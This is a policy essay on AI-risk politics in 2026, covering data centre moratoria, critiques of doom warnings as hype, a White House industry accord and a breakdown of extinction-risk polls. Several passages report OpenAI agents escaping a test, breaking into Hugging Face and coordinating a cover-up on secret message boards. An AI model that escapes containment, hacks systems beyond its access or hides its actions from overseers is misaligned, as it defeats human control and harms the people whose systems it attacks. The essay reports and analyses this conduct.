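Masley cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, or at most about 0.1% of a year. The estimate assumes that none of the blocked centres is built elsewhere, so the real delay would probably be shorter. If all 50 states passed such a ban and the delays added up, the total would be between 10 and 21 days.

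*Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, an essay by someone who wants a treaty against superintelligence, suggests that a year-long national freeze on construction might delay the most capable AI by a matter of months. That is longer than the delay estimated by adding up 50 equal state delays. Both figures are rough, since states differ greatly in how much computing they house and the essay's figure is a guess. The effect of a national freeze is very uncertain, but the effect of a ban in one ordinary state looks negligible on either estimate.

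A nationwide halt to data centre construction became less hypothetical in 2026. In July, New York suspended construction of large centres for a year, the first such halt in the country according to Semafor's *NY enacts data center moratorium*. Texas followed in August. In *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, the economics writer Noah Smith said he had thought a few state bans harmless to AI because companies could always build in places like Texas. He now worried that bans in nearly every state would choke off the main source of American growth. He still favoured limits in the long run, because the owners of AI might otherwise bid up the price of energy until ordinary people could not afford it.

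Masley's next objection is that limits on data centres restrict the use of AI more than its training. Companies train their most capable models at perhaps a dozen sites, and he knows of no local campaign that has stopped one. Most new centres run finished models for customers. If opponents stop those, AI becomes slower and more expensive for the public while the companies keep improving it. People would have less experience of what the models can do, which Masley considers a bad trade for safety.

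The same chips can serve customers and train models, as Krueger (2026) points out in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, which weakens this objection. A company short of chips has to choose between the two uses. It might protect training, as Masley expects, but customers pay for much of the research, and researchers need chips for experiments as well as for the largest training runs. A severe shortage should therefore slow training eventually. One county's refusal will not cause such a shortage, though a long national halt might.

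The value of a modest delay depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that even limited or temporary success in holding AI back can make a significant difference. Suppose researchers need five years to learn how to control superintelligence and companies will build it in four. A six-month delay would narrow the gap and give governments more time to negotiate a proper pause, but a ten-hour delay would make no meaningful difference to either. The essay also accepts that the costs of a particular restraint can outweigh its benefits, even while serious danger remains.

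For a construction freeze to help AI safety, the time it gains also has to go to safety work. According to the essay on the Sanders plan, companies would likely spend a freeze getting more out of their existing computers and preparing power supplies for when it ends, and an American halt would not stop China. Masley worries that dangerous training would be harder to find if pressure scattered the chips among smaller buildings or foreign countries, because governments can watch a few gigantic campuses fairly easily.

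He says a national moratorium would prove him wrong if it came with export controls strict enough to stop China catching up. The Sanders bill contains a national moratorium and an export ban, so his case is much stronger against town and state bans than against the bill. But the bill is the least likely of these measures to become law.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who founded a non-profit to educate the public about AI's risks, would target the chips directly. He and 26 other researchers propose a "hardwired pause", in which factories stop making chips that can train AI and instead make chips that can only run approved models. Nobody could use these chips to develop more capable AI, even if they stole or smuggled them. His team calculates that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. This would block training without stopping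 people from using AI, and companies couldn't avoid it by building elsewhere, but it would require far more of governments than refusing a building permit.

### Whether a moratorium would crowd out other rules

Masley imagines an election between a candidate who wants to regulate AI models heavily and one who wants to ban data centres. He suspects voters would see the second as tougher on the industry. A politician who has backed a moratorium has visibly done something about AI, so a later proposal to regulate the models may seem like an unnecessary second AI law. Masley says he does not know whether this will happen.

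The purposes of state moratoria give his worry some support. In *What a Data Center Moratorium Can Buy*, Garofalo and Adelson argue that a pause gives officials time to settle who pays for new power lines, whether data centres deserve tax breaks and how the public should take part in decisions about sites. The bill that New York's legislature passed required regulators to use the year to set new electricity and water rates. These are sensible uses of a year, but a state could finish all of them without anyone discussing how companies test their models.

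The midterm winners want different things. Krueger presents Gina Hinojosa's victory in the race for governor of Texas as a triumph for a candidate who focused on an immediate moratorium. But The National Memo's *Why A Moratorium On New Data Centers Makes Sense* cites reporting that she and other winners want data centres to benefit their communities and do not want to stop them entirely. A company could satisfy that demand with money. Representative Yassamin Ansari, however, said after the election that Democrats should begin the new Congress with a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres in March, and in September he and Greg Casar proposed to halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules. Backing a moratorium plainly did not satisfy him, though he is not a typical politician.

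In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders support communities that weigh up a project's costs, but call the opposition "just a starting point". They say campaigns do best against early, speculative projects that might never have gone ahead. In Saline township, Michigan, officials voted against a centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued the town of 3,000 people and forced a settlement, and construction began. Schneier and Sanders argue that companies can lose many proposals as long as nobody interferes with their larger aim of capturing the value of whole industries, and suspect that the companies may therefore be content with the present fight.

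Schneier and Sanders want to tax AI computing, regulate AI in the states, limit corporate money in politics and build publicly controlled AI. Taylor would probably accept much of this, since she too describes the data centre fights as a way to gain leverage for bigger reforms. But Schneier and Sanders regard concentrated wealth and power as AI's greatest danger, and they want election campaigns to spend less time on superintelligence. Opposition to data centres can lead to several different movements, and most opponents may prefer one that has little to do with extinction.

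### The argument against any mass movement

That possibility was Anton Leicht's main worry about building a popular movement. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, he argued that people join movements for broad ideas and specific demands, then judge them by whether they win those demands. AI safety needs demands that change as the technology does. A movement built around pausing at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, would already have been unworkable when he wrote. Its leaders would have to either keep campaigning for something useless or change the demand and look like traitors.

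Road safety campaigners can count deaths and use the numbers to decide when to move from seatbelts to speed limits. An AI safety movement can't see the risk of extinction fall in the same way, so Leicht expected more popular causes, such as hostility to big technology companies, to take it over. Data centres are an example, because if Krueger is right that chips matter more than buildings, campaigners will at some point have to persuade people who joined to stop a data centre that the building was not the main concern.

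Leicht also thought that organised campaigning would devalue existing support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. He believed they did so partly because they took the public's opposition to be genuine. If donors who care about AI safety had visibly organised that opposition, politicians could have dismissed it as astroturf, a paid imitation of a grassroots campaign.

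Joining an existing movement avoids some of this, because safety donors did not create the opposition to data centres, but it does not stop the accusation. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge proposed centre in Utah, claimed that over 90% of the protesters against it came from outside the state or county and were being bussed in. Taylor called this absurd. Large gifts from safety donors would make such claims easier to believe. Joining also does nothing to prevent capture, since safety campaigners would be junior partners in a movement that others started for their own reasons.

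Leicht preferred narrow groups with an obvious stake in one issue, such as young people, workers or artists. That resembles the harms-first strategy, though he wanted the groups to stay separate. His claim that warnings about loss of control had failed to catch on as a political platform has looked weaker since September 2026, but his point about changing demands does not depend on how popular those warnings are.

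### Using an argument one thinks is false

Masley began writing because people told him they avoided chatbots for the sake of the climate, when he estimated that a prompt used about as much energy as ten Google searches. He then found similar confusion about data centres. One influential headline led readers to think that a data centre's water use had dried up people's taps, but the article was about the centre's construction, not the water it used in operation. He thinks most popular stories about data centres are misleading in some similarly simple way.

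Some complaints are valid. Smith accepts Masley's case on water but calls the concern about energy "very real", because data centres already use more than 7% of American electricity. Garofalo and Adelson reply that blaming misinformation is the industry's favourite tactic, and cite a data centre lawyer who said a Nashville community was reacting to "fear, not facts". That is a good reason to check what lobbyists say, but the wrong figures are still wrong, and it is a poor answer to Masley, who fears advanced AI himself.

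Masley argues that people who fear extinction should not repeat claims about water that they believe are false, even if one misleading statistic can seem minor when everyone might die. Anyone with an extreme belief about AI could justify misleading people in the same way, including those who want to build it faster. If every group did this, nobody could learn from anybody else, and he thinks people still have a great deal to learn about AI. False claims also put the speaker's credibility at risk, because people can check a claim about water but not one about extinction, which already sounds far-fetched to most of them. If the water claim turns out to be false, they have little reason to trust the speaker about superintelligence.

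Campaigners can still work with opponents of data centres. They can support a moratorium because it might slow AI, say so openly, and correct inaccurate water figures when they come up. Masley reports that most safety groups he knows already explain the water problem patiently when asked, and that nobody senior has told him to keep quiet, so his objection is mainly a warning about what campaigners might be tempted to do. Silence is harder to judge, because a campaigner who shares a platform with someone making false claims and doesn't correct them hasn't lied but still benefits from the claims.

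Even scrupulous campaigners may be harmed by their association with other opponents of data centres. The essay on the Sanders plan predicts that the public will see any ban on data centres as an environmental measure, whatever its sponsors intend. Opponents of regulation could then dismiss later safety bills as left-wing environmentalism in disguise. That label is harder to attach to moratoria in general after the pause in Texas, which Republicans governed at the time, but it still fits a bill sponsored by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez and nine other House Democrats.

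### Whether opponents come to support safety rules

Even an honest campaign could fail to win anyone over. Masley reads the polls as showing that most opponents of data centres care about local effects, and that very few mention anything like AI safety when they explain their opposition in their own words. He also thinks the environmental complaints can make people harder to persuade. If people oppose data centres because they believe AI is a useless waste of water, that belief gives them no reason to fear superintelligence.

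Krueger believes that voters already want a pause on AI itself. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, released the day after Coxon resigned, 68% supported the proposal from Sanders and Casar and 25% opposed it, according to Common Dreams. This suggests that many opponents of data centres would accept rules on AI models if offered them. It does not show that fighting a data centre made them more willing, since supporters of the fight and people who had never heard of it answered the same question.

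Taylor's case depends on that second claim because it rests on how the fights affect the people who join them. To test the claim, researchers could survey residents before a local campaign begins and again a year after it ends, and compare them with residents of similar towns where no company tried to build a data centre. Towns that blocked a data centre would be especially informative, because their residents no longer have a building to oppose.

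## The case for reassurance, and the charge that warnings are hype

Masley, Taylor and Krueger disagree about data centres, but all three want somebody to restrain the AI companies. Other people think the warnings are the problem, because they help the companies that issue them or frighten the public about something that will not happen. These critics have little in common politically. Some expect AI to make America richer than oil ever did, and others think it mostly works badly.

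### The President's "hoax"

On 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon echoed him. Share prices fell. Two days later, President Trump responded with six posts on his social network. According to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said the idea that AI would destroy the world was even wilder than the "Global Warming Scam". He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

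He argued that the same people keep raising false alarms. Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’* quotes him saying that those who attack AI and data centres had earlier predicted that climate change would end the world, and were now "on to the next one". Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes a milder version that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, gave reporters. Johnson said the media and social media whip up fear of a catastrophe until everybody believes they will be dead in ten years, and he called that prediction the hoax.

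Many predicted apocalypses have failed to arrive. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but a weaker one than it seems, because nobody would be left to look back on a correct prediction of extinction. Climate change is also a bad example of a failed prediction, since the planet has warmed much as scientists said it would. Johnson was more careful, but he was answering a stronger claim than the one Hubinger had made. Hubinger was alarmed by a risk of just over 10%, which leaves a nearly 90% chance that humanity survives the decade.

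Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a reason to distrust them, but it could also be a sign that they are serious. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* adds that he has spent millions of dollars on shares in companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle. He therefore has a financial interest in reassuring the public, much as Anthropic's critics say it has one in alarming them, and we can't judge from these interests who is right.

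The main reply to Trump is the break-in at Hugging Face. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that some 1,200 of OpenAI's agents took part, planning the attack and then a cover-up on secret message boards they had built. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated, wrote that the incident felt more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover. Others could reasonably put that figure much lower, since the agents showed no superhuman intelligence. But the break-in was real, so "hoax" is the wrong word even for someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely.

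### What the companies signed

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, with particular attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

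The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, and the text says that turning the steps into law "may make sense" in time. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* notes that the accord sets no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Musk called the arrangement "grading each other's homework", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, and thought it better than companies grading only their own.

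Two weeks later, Trump and industry leaders signed an accord with a clause that seems inconsistent with the earlier posts. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the clause, a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The accord therefore treats AI getting out of hand as a real problem for companies to prevent.

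Events that same week gave mixed evidence on whether companies can police themselves. On 28 September, OpenAI held back a new model, Astra 6.1, because it had failed internal safety tests. The next day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had disregarded internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Internal checks only help when managers act on them. The auditors and board committees are there for cases where managers don't, so the accord has a serious gap in not specifying who appoints the auditors.

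The signatories disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were already "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### Researchers who see no credible risk

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher and co-founder of Adaption, makes a more careful case for calm. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, she accepts that AI has serious risks, such as misinformation and agents with access to people's bank accounts, but asks why the debate centres on one future event instead of the evidence. She recalls that Altman once thought GPT-2, an early language model, too dangerous to release. GPT-2 now seems quaint beside the far stronger models released since.

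The GPT-2 episode is embarrassing for the people who issue warnings. However, OpenAI mainly worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it misjudged a danger much smaller than extinction. Hooker also says a slowdown would be cosmetic, because capable models are already on people's phones. That does not address the extinction argument, which is about systems that companies have yet to build. Her complaint about fairness is harder to answer. A few large companies propose to set the pace for everyone, and she objects to any of them claiming that it alone is responsible enough to carry on while others must stop.

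Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, expects the fear of AI to fade by itself. He told reporters that a six-country survey fitted the classic pattern of a technology panic, in which people fear a technology until they have experience with it. The French results, reported by Clubic, do not fit this pattern well. Fewer than 5% of French 18- to 24-year-olds never use AI, yet 55% of them wanted to pause its development, more than in any other age group. The subgroup is small and young people differ from their elders in many other ways, so using AI might still calm people somewhat, but it has not reassured this generation so far.

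### Warnings as marketing

AI companies keep describing their own product as potentially lethal, which leads some people to suspect a commercial motive. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, explains that these warnings could help the companies attract investment. AI is hugely expensive and its business model is still speculative, so investors will only keep funding it if they believe it is the most powerful technology in history. If AI can wipe out civilisation, he writes, it can surely handle some work emails. He thinks the warnings can be sincere and still work as advertising, "intentional or not".

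Hubinger's post was easy to read this way because it came weeks before Anthropic's stock-market listing. Axios reported that many people took it for either a terrible gaffe or calculated "fear marketing". Anthropic then warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders. This warning is poor evidence of a sales pitch, since American companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits. OpenAI postponed its listing until it could make "confident safety decisions", though Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

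A related charge is that companies want rules that would hurt their rivals. Economists use the term regulatory capture for an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. If every developer needed costly tests and a licence, for example, Anthropic could afford them and a start-up might not. Sacks accuses Anthropic of this. So does Mistral, a French AI company, which complained in a statement to AFP's *Appels à réguler l'IA* that some companies were using the moment to strengthen their market position. Mistral conceded that careless use of AI agents had already had grave consequences, and said safe use required proper monitoring and strict limits on what agents can access. Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*, reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the American safety debate a cover for his rivals' "negligence".

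On this account, the break-ins resulted from sloppy engineering, which good engineers can fix. That may be true of the summer's incidents, but the same precautions might not hold against a far more capable system. Mistral also has a product to sell. Its business is helping companies build and own their AI models, and Mensch told businesses on X that if they kept doing so, there would be no apocalypse for them.

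Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives the fullest reply, much of it based on dates. In October 2013, in a 62-page strategy conversation with Yudkowsky and others, Amodei discussed whether superintelligence might destroy humanity. He did not work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was already publicly worried about a race in which companies neglect safety.

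Alexander also points to people with nothing to sell. Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, and over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Others risked or gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions too. Hinton is a weaker example than Alexander suggests, because he worked at Google until 2023, but he resigned to speak more freely. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest prize with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried, but he has a commercial interest in AI because he runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

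This refutes the idea that marketing departments invented the warnings. It is a much weaker objection to Serazio, who never said they did. A company can hire people who have long and sincerely held this fear, then discover that it impresses investors. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* accepts that there are many true believers, but says their view spread through the industry as much because it suited companies as because it was insightful.

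Whether the capture theory holds depends on which rules a company asks for. Trump thinks strict regulation would bankrupt the AI companies, while his adviser thinks it would entrench one of them. Either could happen. A licence that only rich companies can afford would protect Anthropic, and so might a freeze that left it in the lead. But a ban on training more capable models would take away much of what its investors are paying for. Politicians can judge the proposals by whom they would hurt, without deciding whether Amodei means what he says. Ordinary listeners do seem to care about sincerity. In the French survey, about twice as many people thought the industry's worried employees were sincere as suspected marketing.

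### Attention taken from present harms

Critics on the left make a different complaint, that talk of doom takes attention away from biased systems, the treatment of workers and the power of a few companies. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, uses the word "criti-hype", which the scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, but thinks they have mistaken a turn of phrase for a fact. Engineers say a language model has "goals" because this helps them predict its output, but Seymour thinks it has no more goals than a thermostat. In his view, people who predict extinction treat these imaginary goals as real causes that produce further goals, such as staying switched on.

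However, a machine can be dangerous even if nothing inside it resembles wanting. A chess program has no desires, yet it finds a way around most human defences. If a system reliably produces steps towards some result, and produces different steps when people block the first ones, the damage is the same whether or not the word "goal" is strictly correct. OpenAI's agents got out of a test and into another company in much this way.

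Seymour's political point still holds despite this objection. When people talk about what AI might decide, they talk less about what its owners have already decided. The Contrarian calls superintelligence an "accountability sink", the writer Dan Davies's term for something that absorbs the blame for decisions people made. "Rogue agents broke out" is more exciting than "OpenAI ran a test it had not secured", but it leaves out who was responsible. Timnit Gebru, known for her research on bias in facial analysis, argued in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that companies market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby to regulate themselves, so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws.

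The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* gives the grimmest example. Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist, reported in 2024 that the Israeli army had used an AI tool called Lavender to list people to kill in Gaza, and other software to track them to their family homes before bombing them. In this account, people used the systems as they meant to, so a law that only stopped AI from going rogue would not have affected what they did.

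Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, blames journalists too. When Hinton told a BBC interviewer that a risk above 10% was "not unreasonable", she could only answer "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks the industry has taught the public to respond with awe, and that optimists and doomsayers both make the technology seem more impressive by insisting on its immense power. He is right that building AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects on the world. But that also applies to sceptical AI researchers, so his point is a better argument for questioning everyone more closely than for reassurance.

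The best reply is that people can worry about both present harms and extinction. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, says nobody can trust the AI billionaires, but that we should take them seriously when they say the technology is dangerous. She wants strict rules that cover the harm they have already done as well as future harm. Legal liability would help with both, and someone can agree with Gebru about liability without agreeing with her about extinction. Survey experiments have found little sign that warnings of extinction make ordinary people care less about present harms.

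Politicians may be easier to distract than the public, since they have time for only a few bills. The White House accord is some evidence of this. It names cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, but none of its four layers deals with jobs, discrimination or the power of the companies that signed it.

### The industry's case for data centres

The reassurance on data centres is mostly about money. Trump says AI and data centres will be the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History". Companies promise towns jobs and tax revenue, and their allies add that America must build quickly to stay ahead of China. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reported that, after the White House lunch, Trump said the executives had also agreed to give local schools more money or take steps to reduce energy costs, though neither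 promise is among the accord's four steps.

Axios' *The coming data center comms offensive* describes an industry divided over how to win public support. Microsoft has gone furthest in changing what it offers. In 2026, after local opposition made it abandon a planned data centre in Wisconsin, it published its "Community-First AI Infrastructure" programme. The programme promises to cover the electricity costs Microsoft's data centres create, use less water and replenish what they use, add jobs, enlarge the local tax base and invest in the area. Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, told Axios that specific programmes work better than changing the message. Jim Prosser, a communications strategist who has worked for Google and Twitter, agrees, and says companies cannot simply "persuade away" a material problem.

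The rival camp wants to argue back harder. Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute proposes "data center dividends", modelled on the payments Alaskans receive from oil, in which a town gives residents some of a data centre's taxes as cheques or scholarships. He also wants to expose foreign influence on the opposition, although he acknowledges that most of it is organic. A dividend would make the benefit easy to see, but it would use tax revenue the town could otherwise spend on roads and schools. There would also be less to share where officials have granted the company a tax break.

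Shaw's view is plausible, though Axios reports no test of it. Most residents would hear about Microsoft's programme from Microsoft, so they would still have to decide whether to believe the company. Axios suggests having credible independent groups track whether companies keep their commitments. A contract that sets out who pays for new power lines would be even better for a town.

Competition with China is a separate argument, and it does not show that AI is safe. Amodei said after the White House lunch that "whoever wins AI wins" and immediately added that the technology has very real risks. Someone who expects superintelligence to escape its makers' control has little reason to care which country builds it. The argument is more persuasive to people who mainly fear what a hostile government would do with AI it can control.

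OpenAI strategist Drew Pusateri doubts that better terms will be enough. Like Brookings, he sees data centres as a stand-in for broader fears. He argued on X that if people are really rejecting AI itself, it is "deeply unclear" how far improvements on water, noise or electricity can change opinion. A resident who opposes a data centre because she expects AI to take her job has no reason to change her mind when Microsoft pays its own electricity costs.

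## How many people believe AI could end humanity

In 2026 polls, between 27% and 73% of Americans said that they believe AI could end humanity or worry that it might, depending on the poll. That 46-point gap is too large to be due to chance alone. The pollsters asked different questions, so the same person can count as worried in one poll and unworried in another without changing her mind.

### The polls side by side

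The lowest figure comes from The Argument, an online political magazine, which polled registered voters three months before Coxon resigned (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). Public First, a London research firm, polled Americans for Politico in the week after the resignation (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). The highest figure is in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos ran a poll in October.

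Some older polls help explain the differences. YouGov (2025) has asked Americans the same question repeatedly, and asked a different one with Yahoo in October 2025. The research group Rethink Priorities (2023) asked about extinction within fixed periods.

| Pollster and date | What it asked | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 14 April 2023 | How likely AI is to cause extinction within 10 years, and within 50 | 2,444 US adults | At least moderately likely: 9% within 10 years, 22% within 50 |
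| YouGov, 27–30 June 2025 | Concern about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 1,112 US adult citizens | 16% very concerned, 27% somewhat |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Whether AI is likely to destroy humanity | US adults | 53% likely |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 3,008 registered voters | 27% likely |
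| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | How great the risk is that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 2,064 US adults | 17% almost certain, 20% significant risk, 26% moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac University, released 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | US adults | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | How high the risk is | US adults | 33% high |

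The results of the 2026 polls are closer to each other than their headlines suggest. If we count only the strongest answers, 27% of respondents in The Argument's poll thought extinction likely, 33% in the October poll saw a high risk, 37% in Politico's called the risk significant or destruction almost certain, and 38% in Quinnipiac's were very concerned. Among the least worried, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 22% in the Politico poll saw a very small risk or none. In Quinnipiac's poll, 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

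Roughly a third of Americans take the danger that AI could end humanity very seriously, and about a quarter dismiss it. The rest fall in between or have no opinion, and the headline figure depends mostly on whether the pollster counts them.

### Concern and likelihood

YouGov and Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were, while The Argument and Rethink Priorities asked how likely they thought extinction was. Concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as on its probability, so someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of killing everybody can reasonably say she is very concerned.

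YouGov's question is also ambiguous. Some respondents may say how worried they are given how unlikely they think the event is, while others may take the question to be about how bad the end of the human race would be, to which "very concerned" is the only reasonable answer. A commenter in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a forum discussion of YouGov's first poll on the subject, respected the pollster but thought the wording probably biased the results.

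Quinnipiac's wording is even easier to agree with. It asked whether systems that do not exist yet "could potentially threaten" humanity's survival, which is a much weaker claim than that they will end it. A person could agree with that claim about nearly any powerful technology. This may be why Quinnipiac's total is the highest, although it also polled at the end of a frightening month.

Questions about likelihood avoid this problem, but few people have worked out a probability of human extinction before a pollster asks for one, and some may use the answer to express a mood. Another commenter in the forum discussion recalled a survey in which over half of young people said humanity was doomed because of climate change. The commenter added that Green parties in Europe had not seen the surge in support one might expect if those people literally believed it.

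Some of the 17% who told Public First that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity may likewise have meant that they were very unhappy about AI. Few researchers think that outcome is almost certain, and even Hubinger, whose warning alarmed Congress, put the chance at just over 10% in the next decade. Careless respondents could also have added a few percentage points to such an extreme answer.

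### How soon, and how bad

In Rethink Priorities' poll, the share of people who thought extinction at least moderately likely rose from 9% to 22% when the period grew from 10 years to 50. Those answers are quite consistent. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 0.5% chance of killing everyone in any given year. The chance that it happens at some point within n years is

1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ,

which is about 5% for 10 years and 22% for 50. She might well call the second figure moderately likely and the first unlikely. Most of the other questions set no deadline, so one respondent may have had the next decade in mind and another the next thousand years. Coxon's warning was about the end of this decade, and a respondent who rejected his date could still agree with most of the pollsters' statements.

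The event named in a poll question matters as much as the date. "Extinction" means that nobody is left. "Destroy humanity" can mean that too, but respondents could also take it to mean a collapse of civilisation, or a world in which people survive but machines have taken over everything that made life worth living. This may explain part of the gap between the 53% in the Yahoo/YouGov poll and the 27% in The Argument's. Coxon can't explain the gap, because both polls took place before September 2026. However, one poll sampled adults and the other registered voters, and they were eight months apart, so these differences may also have contributed.

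Polls closer together in time also suggest that softer wording, such as a threat to humanity rather than the end of the human race, gets higher figures. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes a national poll from April 2025 in which 56% of Americans worried that AI would threaten the future of humanity. YouGov's question about the end of the human race got 37% in March and 43% in June of that year. In May 2023, Reuters and Ipsos asked whether AI threatens humanity, and Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds* reports that 70% of Donald Trump's 2020 voters and 60% of Joe Biden's agreed. A month earlier, YouGov had found 46% of all adults concerned about the end of the human race. However, different pollsters asked each question, and their samples may have differed too.

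Results can even depend on whether the question names a specific technology. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens whether they were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and 41% were. Yet in 2023, 70% of Americans thought nuclear weapons, which are also a technology, were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. If the 2026 respondents had considered every technology, many more than 41% should have been concerned. Presumably most of them thought of phones and computers. When a question names AI or nuclear weapons, people have something definite to imagine, and they answer about that.

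### The middle option

Public First offered a scale with "moderate risk" in the middle, and 26% of Americans chose it. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* splits the lower end into 15% who saw a very small risk and 7% who saw none, which leaves about 15% who gave no view. An editor could therefore publish four accurate headlines from the same answers:

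- 17% of Americans think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity
- 37% see at least a significant risk
- 63% see at least a moderate risk
- 78% see some risk

News reports usually described the 63% figure as "two-thirds" or "a majority". This is a fair summary, but people also choose a middle option when they have no settled opinion and do not want to look hysterical or complacent. The probability people mean by "moderate" also depends on the risk. It might mean 40% for losing a bet, while a sensible person might call a 2% risk of everyone dying moderate or enormous.

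The four figures are reason to doubt any claim that a majority "believes AI will destroy humanity". Only a minority in the Politico poll said anything close to that. Most Americans did treat it as a real possibility, which is remarkable for an idea that campaigners long expected people to laugh at.

### One person, seven answers

A nurse might think there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone this century, most likely because someone uses it to design a virus. The risk might bother her, but not enough to keep her awake at night.

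A person who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction can answer truthfully in seven polls and be counted among the worried in three but not in the other four. She tells YouGov and Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned, and Public First that the risk is moderate, so she is part of YouGov's 43%, Quinnipiac's 73% and Politico's 63%. Because she considers a 5% chance unlikely, she tells The Argument and Yahoo that extinction is unlikely. The October pollsters cannot count her among those who see a high risk, and Rethink Priorities would find that she thinks extinction is unlikely within both 10 and 50 years.

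She would also move from the worried majority in the Politico poll to the unworried side if she decided that 5% was better described as a "very small risk", even though her estimate hadn't changed.

People can also expect AI to end humanity without worrying about it. Her elderly neighbour thinks AI will probably kill everyone in a century or two, but he isn't concerned because he will be dead by then. The Argument would count him as a believer, while YouGov would count him as not worried.

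People who campaign on extinction risk and people who think the public cannot grasp it can therefore both cite a respectable poll. The nurse would probably listen to an argument about extinction risk, but none of these poll questions measures whether she would act on it.

### AI against other ways to die

In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but AI ranked only seventh among the nine possible causes in the poll. The figure was 70% for nuclear weapons, 67% for a world war and 62% for an act of God. Only a global inability to have children (36%) and an alien invasion (25%) ranked lower.

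A quarter of the public thinks aliens are at least somewhat likely to wipe us out, so "somewhat likely" can't mean very much in a survey. Some respondents say yes to most frightening things. One in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine possible causes of extinction, while 17% were not concerned about any. The gap between the percentages for AI and nuclear weapons is more informative than either percentage alone, because people who tend to agree raise both.

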